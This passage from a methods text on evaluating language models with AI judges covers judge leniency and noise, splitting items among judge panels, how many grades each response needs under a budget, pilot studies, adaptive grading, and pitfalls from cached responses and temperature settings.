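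Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied how this limits benchmarks of general response quality. Nine judges scored the responses of 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt setup, from 0 to 5. Each judge scored every response three times. Anand's measure of reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems. Write σ_s² for the variance of those real differences and σ_sj² for the variance of the judges' preferences for particular systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, reliability approaches

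σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²).

This is a ceiling because adding items does not reduce σ_sj². A ceiling of 0.600, for example, means that the variance from judges' preferences is two-thirds of the variance from real differences.

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges count as acceptable. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a second copy of another judge reached through a different provider. The table compares all nine with the six current judges left after removing those three. The last two columns give the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items and three scores per judge.

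| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, nine | Judges needed, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Items chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

Scoring instructions also affect the ceiling. On matched items and judges, it rose from 0.623 to 0.798 with MT-Bench's own template, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. Anand also found that resampling only the items made the margin of error 1.3 to 2.8 times too small.

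A common check would not have revealed this. When Anand compared two independent sets of responses from the same system, the usual procedure wrongly found a difference only 2.5% of the time. But a judge that favours a system favours both sets equally, so the result doesn't apply to comparisons between different systems.

Pairwise grading, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, almost removed the ceiling. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 items, and the ceiling was 0.986. Two judges may disagree about whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4 and still agree that it is better than another, which probably explains much of the improvement. Only 11 systems had complete results, but even the lower end of the 95% interval was 0.934.

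Pairwise grading has its own bias, however. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so each pair needs to be graded in both orders. Pairwise grading also can only show which of two models is safer, so a developer who wants to publish a harm rate still has to grade responses one at a time.

### Dividing the items among several judges

Using several judges can cost no more than using one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes shuffling the items and assigning the judges in rotation. With five judges and 400 items, each judge grades 80. If the goal is to estimate the average score across these five judges, their differences in overall leniency cancel out because each judge has equal weight.

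They tested the method with five models that also served as judges, on MT-Bench and on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations. On MT-Bench, the judge's leniency accounted for more than 94% of the variance of a score from one judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, scored 5.99 ± 0.23 out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 8.39 ± 0.16 with Llama 3.3 70B. The standard deviation between judges was 6% to 11% of the scale's range, depending on the tested model, so the 3 percentage points in the 400-item example may be modest.

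Zhu and colleagues then checked how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did. With five judge calls per MT-Bench question, the rate was 51% for a single judge, 33% for judges assigned at random, 27% when all five judges graded the same response, and 20% for rotation. With 50 calls per question, the rate fell to 0.2% for rotation but stayed at about 50% for a single judge.

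The table applies the idea to the 400-item benchmark, assuming that judges differ only in overall leniency:

| Design | Judge calls | Standard error, these judges | Standard error, judges of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 400 | 0.0200 | 0.0361 |
| Five judges, 80 items each | 400 | 0.0200 | 0.0241 |
| Ten judges, 40 items each | 400 | 0.0200 | 0.0221 |
| Five judges, all items each | 2,000 | 0.0173 | 0.0219 |

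Splitting the items among five judges removes most of the extra error at the same cost. If the claim is about the average of these particular judges, the middle column is right, and the analyst resamples items separately within each judge's share. If the judges represent a wider group, a variance of σ_J²/5 remains, and the jackknife should leave out one judge's share at a time.

### Estimating the variation between judges

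A developer can estimate σ_J by having several judges grade the same items. Messing recommends a small pilot study in which every judge grades every item under each of several wordings of the grading prompt. Using the same items for every judge prevents differences between items from being mistaken for differences between judges.

For one wording, the calculation is short. Take the variance of the judges' average grades and subtract the part due to noise:

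σ̂_J² = (variance of the M judge averages) − σ̂_e²/n,

where M is the number of judges and σ̂_e² is the variance left in single grades after removing each item's average and each judge's average. Suppose three judges mark 17%, 20% and 23% of the same 400 responses harmful, and σ̂_e² is 0.05. The estimate is 0.0009 − 0.000125 = 0.000775, so σ̂_J is 0.028.

With several wordings, a mixed-effects model, which estimates all the variances together, does the same job. If σ_W² is the variance between wordings and σ_JW² the variance from judges reacting differently to them, then a score that averages M judges and V wordings has

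variance of the score = σ_J²/M + σ_W²/V + σ_JW²/(MV) + terms that shrink with n.

Alternatively, the analyst can bootstrap items and judges together:

1. Draw 400 items with replacement.
2. Independently draw M − 1 of the M judges with replacement.
3. Average the stored grades that these judges gave these items.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the averages.

Step 2 draws one judge fewer than the panel contains for the same reason as in the survey bootstrap, but here the correction is large. With a panel of three, drawing three judges instead of two would make the judge part of the variance a third too small. If there are several prompt wordings, the analyst draws those in the same way. Redrawing the judges requires no new calls because every judge has already graded every item.

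Three judges say very little about σ_J, however many items they grade. If the judges' leniency is normally distributed and the estimate is 0.03, these are the 95% intervals for the true value:

| Judges | 95% interval for σ_J |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.016 to 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.018 to 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.021 to 0.055 |
| 30 | 0.024 to 0.040 |

Survey researchers have long had this difficulty. Biemer and Stokes call estimates of interviewer effects "notoriously unstable" when there are only a few interviewers. Groves and Magilavy, in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, found the estimates unstable even with the typical 30 to 40 interviewers, and improved them by combining results across questions and surveys. A benchmark publisher could similarly combine estimates across hazard categories and tested models. The interval for the score also needs a larger multiplier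 when there are few judges. If most of the variance comes from the judges, the multiplier is close to 4.30 with three judges and 2.78 with five, instead of 1.96.

The judges should also differ enough to count as separate judges. Anand found that accessing the same model through a second provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as using different current models. Among five open-weight judges, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them. Using ten judges from one company may therefore underestimate σ_J.

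### When the judge is part of the benchmark

A benchmark's publisher may object that this variation is not error. If the published method names a judge and a grading prompt, the score is by definition the rate at which that judge marks responses harmful. Using a stricter judge would create a different benchmark, just as using harder questions would. On this view, the interval should not include σ_J, and resampling items with their stored grades gives the correct interval.

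The objection is correct for a claim about the named judge. It is also hard to say which judges the alternative target should include, because nobody draws judges at random from a population, and Anand's ceiling for MT-Bench rose from 0.600 to 0.798 when three judges were removed from the panel. Messing acknowledges that evaluators usually choose judges deliberately, and that the corrected intervals are too wide if the target is a fixed panel. Naming the judge in advance also stops developers from trying several judges and publishing the most favourable result.

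Most readers want to know how often the tested model does something harmful rather than how often one particular judge labels its responses harmful, so the judge's leniency is a source of error. An interval that leaves out this error is acceptable only if the publisher states the narrower claim, for example "this judge marked 20% of responses harmful, with a 95% interval of 16.1% to 23.9% for new prompts of this kind".

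Adding judges only partly helps to support the broader claim, because judges can share the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues note that averaging a panel's grades does not remove a bias that all its judges share. In Anand's analysis of a summarisation benchmark, going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the rank correlation with expert opinion only from 0.596 to 0.710.

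Human labels measure the named judge's bias directly. In the earlier example, 140 randomly chosen labels lowered the estimated harm rate from 20% to 14.3%, with a standard error of 0.025 after tuning. Five judges grading 80 items each give a similar standard error, 0.0241, but if they all raise the same false alarms, their average will stay near 20%. People also differ in leniency. On the summarisation benchmark, human experts varied more than language models in their preferences for particular systems, relative to the real differences between systems. Several people should therefore share the labelling.

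A publisher who makes only the narrower claim still has to account for the judge's leniency when the judge changes, for instance because its provider withdraws the model. The old and new judges should both grade the same saved responses, so that the publisher can estimate the shift in leniency and not mistake it for a change in safety. If both judges have the ω² of 0.05 from the example and differ only in overall leniency, one grade from each judge on each of 400 responses gives an estimate of the shift with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

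## How many times to grade each response

One grade per item is enough for a valid interval that covers new prompts of the same kind. An interval for a fixed set of saved responses needs at least two grades per item, to measure the judge noise. More grades only narrow the interval, and spending the same money on new items might narrow it more.

### The best number for a fixed budget

Let c_item be the cost of one more item, including writing the prompt and running the tested model, and let c_grade be the cost of one grade. With n items and m grades each, the developer spends n(c_item + m·c_grade), and the variance of the score is (τ² + ω²/m)/n. Multiplying the two cancels n:

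cost × variance = (c_item + m·c_grade)(τ² + ω²/m).

For any budget, the best m makes this product smallest. Multiplying it out gives four terms. Two of them, c_item·τ² and c_grade·ω², do not depend on m. The term m·c_grade·τ² grows with m, and c_item·ω²/m shrinks. The total is smallest where the growing and shrinking terms are equal, at

m* = √[ω²·c_item / (τ²·c_grade)].

In the 400-item example, ω²/τ² is 0.05/0.11, or about 0.45. If an item costs the same as a grade, m* is 0.67, so one grade is best. If the item is a long transcript of an AI agent at work and costs twenty times as much as a grade, m* is 3.0. Each row of the table spends as much as 400 items with one grade each, which would give a standard error of 0.0200:

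| Cost of an item, in grades | Best number of grades | Items | Standard error | Standard error with five grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.0200 | 0.0300 |
| 5 | 2 | 342 | 0.0199 | 0.0224 |
| 20 | 3 | 365 | 0.0186 | 0.0189 |
| 100 | 7 | 377 | 0.0176 | 0.0177 |

The savings are modest even for expensive items, and buying many grades for cheap items can make the interval much wider. If an item costs the same as a grade, five grades per item make the interval 50% wider than one grade would on the same budget.

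Since m* is rarely a whole number, it helps to know when to add one more grade. Going from m to m + 1 grades is worthwhile if c_item/c_grade is greater than m(m + 1)τ²/ω². In the example, a second grade is worthwhile if an item costs more than 4.4 times as much as a grade, and a third if it costs more than 13.2 times as much. Most real safety judges grade more consistently than the one in the example. At the same 20% harm rate, the threshold for a second grade rises to 7.4 with the ω² of 0.034 measured for GPT-5.4-mini, and to 89 with Claude-Haiku-4.5's 0.0035.

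c_item includes everything the developer pays only once per item. For example, some providers charge less when a request repeats the beginning of an earlier one, so a second grading of a long transcript can cost less than the first. The difference between the two prices counts towards c_item. However, Anand reports that the discount never took effect in a study that graded every response three times.

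The formula also assumes that the developer can get more items. Messing tested what happens when the items run out, using 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. MMLU is marked with an answer key, so the repeated calls were to the tested models rather than to a judge. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design guided by a pilot study. That design used all the questions before asking any again in other wordings. Asking each question once did well until the questions ran out, but then its error stopped falling, and at larger budgets the pilot-guided design had about half as much error.

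### Estimating the two variances from a pilot

A small pilot provides both variances:

1. Draw 100 items at random from the benchmark.
2. Have the judge grade each of them twice in separate requests, with the prompt and settings planned for the full run.
3. Halve the share of items whose two grades disagree. This is ω̂².
4. Compute the variance of the 100 item averages and subtract ω̂²/2. This is τ̂².
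5. Put both estimates and the two costs into the formula for m*.

Suppose the judge grades 100 items twice each, marking 15 harmful both times, 75 safe both times, and 10 harmful once and safe once. Then ω̂² is 0.10/2 = 0.05. The item averages are 15 ones, 10 halves and 75 zeros, with a variance of 0.136. Subtracting ω̂²/2 gives τ̂² = 0.136 − 0.025 = 0.111. If a transcript costs as much as 20 grades, m* is again 3.0.

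Without the subtraction in step 4, judge noise is counted as variation between items. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show this with a related measurement, how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt. In one control experiment, all the prompts were identical, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per prompt, the estimate for a Qwen judge was 0.0406 before correction and −0.0053 after. They prove that two independent calls are enough to remove this bias. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative by chance, as it was here, and the developer can then treat it as zero.

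A pilot of 100 items estimates ω² only roughly, but that is good enough for choosing m. If the pilot finds 10 disagreements, the 95% interval for ω² runs from about 0.028 to 0.087, so the best number of grades for the expensive transcripts could be anywhere from two to five. If three is best, choosing two or five at the same total cost raises the standard error only from 0.0186 to 0.0188 or 0.0189.

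The pilot grades can count towards the final score if the pilot items were chosen at random. The developer first averages the grades within each item, so items with two grades get no more weight than items with one.

### Another grade or another response

A developer can also spend money on new responses to the same prompts. Zhu and colleagues split the variance of a score in a way that makes the comparison easy. Leaving out differences between judges, with r responses per prompt and m grades per response,

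variance of the score = σ_P²/n + σ_R²/(nr) + ω²/(nrm),

where σ_P² is the variance between prompts and σ_R² the variance between a model's responses to the same prompt. New prompts shrink all three terms, new responses shrink the last two, and new grades shrink only the last.

In the earlier version of the 400-item example, the model complied with 80 of the prompts half the time. In that version, σ_P² is 0.06, and σ_R² and ω² are both 0.05. Grading one response five times gives a standard error of 0.0173 for prompts of this kind, while grading five responses once each gives 0.0141.

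Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, measured both kinds of variation for three chat products. This part of Microsoft's benchmark has 120 questions about business documents and lists 5,414 claims that good answers should contain. They put every question to each product three times and graded each set of responses three times. Three judges voted on every claim. These are the standard deviations of the overall score, in percentage points:

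| Product | Between sets of responses | Between gradings of the same responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Response variation was about 1.6 to 3.1 times judge variation, so Shaik and colleagues advise spending on more responses rather than more gradings. The formula for m* uses variances, and their ratio is roughly 2.6 to 9.6. By that formula, grading the same response a second time is worthwhile only if a response costs more than about 5 to 19 times as much as a grading, depending on the product.

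These ratios are rough because each product has only three sets of responses. A three-judge vote also varies less than a single judge's grade, so judge noise would probably matter more on a benchmark with one judge. The 95% intervals, from ±0.6 to ±1.1 points, account for new runs on the same 120 questions but not for new questions.

An agent's scores can vary more between repeated runs of the same scenario than between scenarios. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, found this on all nine of its measures. It attributes 40% to 80% of the variance in its judge-graded measures to repeated runs, and estimates the judge's own variation separately. If runs accounted for 80% of the variance and scenarios for 20%, running every scenario twice would cut the variance of the average by 40%, while doubling the number of scenarios would cut it by 50%. A second run may still be the better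 choice, because it doesn't require writing new scenarios.

Some developers regrade a benchmark a few times to check that the judge is stable. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, reports three gradings of the same outputs. For most models, the standard deviation of the average score was very small compared with the gaps between models. This is good evidence that the averages are stable, but individual grades can still vary. In the 400-item example, a fifth of the grades are coin tosses, yet the score's standard deviation across full regradings is only 1.1 percentage points.

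If several judges are available, a grade from another judge is usually more useful than a repeat from the same one. Anand searched for the best way to divide budgets of 120, 360 and 1,080 grades on MT-Bench among items, judges and repeats. In the best designs, every judge graded every item once, with 30 items and 4 judges for the smallest budget, 60 items and 6 judges for the middle one, and 108 items and 10 judges for the largest. Anand counted only the cost of grades, so repeats could still be justified when items are expensive.

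### Verdicts on a single response

Far more grades are needed when the result for one response matters, such as when a developer wants to know whether a particular transcript shows a serious failure. Errors in single grades largely cancel out in an average over 400 items, so one grade per item estimates the average pᵢ of the saved responses to within about 2.2 percentage points. But a single grade gives little information about the pᵢ of an individual response.

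Suppose the judge marks a response harmful 70% of the time. A single grade then matches the judge's usual verdict 70% of the time, the majority of five grades matches it 84% of the time, and the majority of fifteen matches it 95% of the time. If the judge marks the response harmful 60% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 65 grades, and at 50% the judge has no usual verdict.

Yagubyan's 50 repeated comparisons per task show the same pattern in real judges. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the median across tasks was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because most of the inconsistency came from a minority of tasks. Yagubyan then drew smaller numbers of verdicts at random and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50:

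| Tasks | Verdicts needed for 90% agreement | Verdicts needed for 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with under 10% minority verdicts | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. On the hardest tasks, that majority is partly a matter of luck, so a verdict that disagrees with it is not always wrong. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers between trials, so some verdicts may have changed because the grader favoured the answer shown first.

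Yagubyan recommends at least ten trials per question for benchmarks too, because about 13.6 outcomes in 100 would be wrong with a single trial. That figure overstates the problem for an average, because wrong outcomes in opposite directions cancel. At the inconsistency Yagubyan measured, the share of wins on a 100-question benchmark would have a standard deviation between gradings of at most about 3.3 percentage points. The choice of questions can contribute a standard deviation of up to 5 points, which repeated grading does not reduce.

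*The Instability of Safety* recommends drawing at least three responses per prompt, but this recommendation is also about labeling individual prompts reliably. One response from the Llama model got the same label as the majority of 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts, and it took three responses to reach 95%. A developer who only wants the overall harm rate can use one response per prompt.

Even a large majority of grades can be wrong if the judge makes the same mistake each time, so for a single important transcript it is better to have a person read it.

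### Spending grades where the judge wavers

Giving every item the same number of grades wastes most of them, since 320 of the 400 items in the example get the same grade every time. An adaptive method gives extra grades to the items whose grades vary.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose adding each new grade to the item with the largest σᵢ²/mᵢ, where σᵢ² is the variance of item i's grades and mᵢ is the number collected so far. The number of grades per item ends up roughly proportional to the item's variance. Because the variances are unknown at first, the method starts by grading all items equally often, then uses deliberately high estimates of the variances so that no item stops receiving grades too early.

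They tested the adaptive method on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a collection with human quality ratings, by drawing from 30 stored ratings per response. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the largest error in any response's average rating was 0.27 points after 50,000 draws. With equal allocation, the largest error was 0.41 points after 50,000 draws and 0.29 after 100,000, so the adaptive method needed about half as many draws for similar accuracy. But its first phase, which divides draws equally among responses, used about 20 draws per response, more than would be practical for most benchmarks.

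That method is designed to reduce the largest error on any single item. To estimate the average score of a fixed set of responses, the best number of grades for each item is instead proportional to its standard deviation σᵢ, a rule known as Neyman allocation. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives both rules from one formula and extends it to judges with different prices, in which case each item's grades should all come from the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. The paper assumes that every judge gives an item the same average grade, but real judges can differ in leniency.

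Suppose the developer knew which 80 items were coin tosses and had 2,000 grades to spend. One grade for each stable item leaves 21 for each coin-toss item:

| What the claim covers | Five grades for every item | 21 for coin-toss items, 1 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| These 400 saved responses | 0.0050 | 0.0024 |
| Prompts of this kind | 0.0173 | 0.0168 |

Adaptive grading halves the standard error of an estimate for the saved responses, but barely changes it for an estimate that generalizes to prompts of this kind, because τ² stays the same. It is therefore hardly worth doing for a published harm rate.

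In practice, the developer first has to find the items whose grades vary. If pᵢ is 0.1, two grades agree 82% of the time, which makes the estimated variance zero. A method that relied on this estimate alone would never grade the item again. Lee, Kim and colleagues prevent this by adding a safety margin to every estimated standard deviation. With 400 items, grades of 0 and 1, and a 5% risk of error, their margin falls below 0.5, the largest standard deviation such grades can have, only after 84 pilot grades per item. With a smaller pilot, the margin outweighs the estimates and the method divides the grades almost equally among the items.

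Adaptive grading also changes how to compute the score and its interval, because the analyst must average each item's grades before averaging across items. Pooling the 2,000 grades in the example would give each coin-toss item 21 times the weight of any other item and produce a harm rate of 44% instead of 20%.

A less obvious error arises when the same grades determine which items get more grades and also count towards the score. Suppose the developer grades every item twice, adds three grades whenever the first two disagree, and averages all the grades. For an item with a pᵢ of 0.3, the expected average is 0.25. The extra grades tend to lower the item's average from 0.5 when the first two disagree, but an item whose first two grades are both safe stays at 0. If the 80 uncertain items all had a pᵢ of 0.3, the expected harm rate would be about one percentage point too low. Resampling whole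 items does not reveal this, because every replicate contains the same bias.

The remedy is to use the first grades, the pilot grades, only to decide how many more each item gets, and to compute the score from the later ones, with at least one for every item. The item averages are then unbiased, and s²/n remains correct for prompts of this kind even though items have different numbers of grades. For the saved responses, the variance is Σ(σ̂ᵢ²/mᵢ)/n², where mᵢ counts only the later grades. If an item has only one later grade, σᵢ² must be estimated from its pilot grades.

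### When repeated grades agree too well

A pilot can show almost no judge noise because the repeated grades are copies. Anand sent requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to the model providers. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of earlier responses, so the estimated noise was zero. Anand had logged an identifier for every response and noticed that the identifiers of supposedly new responses repeated.

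With copied grades, the interval for saved responses shrinks to zero width, but the interval for prompts of this kind is still valid. If a developer collects five grades for each of 400 items without realizing that four of the five are copies, every item average is 0 or 1. The variance of the averages is then 0.16 instead of 0.12, and s²/n gives a standard error of 0.0200, which is correct for a score that contains only one grade per item. The developer has still paid for four useless grades per item, unless the gateway supplies copies for free. Comparing response identifiers before the full run is an easy way to check for copies.

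Setting the temperature to 0 can have a similar effect even when every grade is new. Feng and colleagues had a Qwen judge compare answers for 40 items under 48 wordings of the grading prompt, with four calls for each wording and order of the answers. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the probability that two identical requests led to different verdicts fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but their measure of how much the verdicts depended on the wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The increase appeared again on 320 new items with 24 new wordings. A second judge, Gemma, showed a smaller increase.

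They explain the effect with a simple model. Suppose one wording makes the judge lean towards "harmful" and another makes it lean equally far towards "safe". At temperature 1, the judge gives the verdict it leans towards 73% of the time, so two calls with the same wording disagree 39% of the time. At temperature 0.2, it gives that verdict 99.3% of the time, and two such calls disagree only 1.3% of the time. If each call uses a randomly chosen wording, however, two calls disagree half the time at either temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore only shifts the source of disagreement from repeated calls to the choice of wording, which regrading with one prompt cannot detect.

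A pilot at temperature 0 will therefore usually show that one grade per item is enough, since repeats would add almost nothing at that setting. This does not mean that the score is more precise. In the earlier example, moving the judge to temperature 0 left the standard error at 0.0200, and extra grades could not reduce it as they do at temperature 1.
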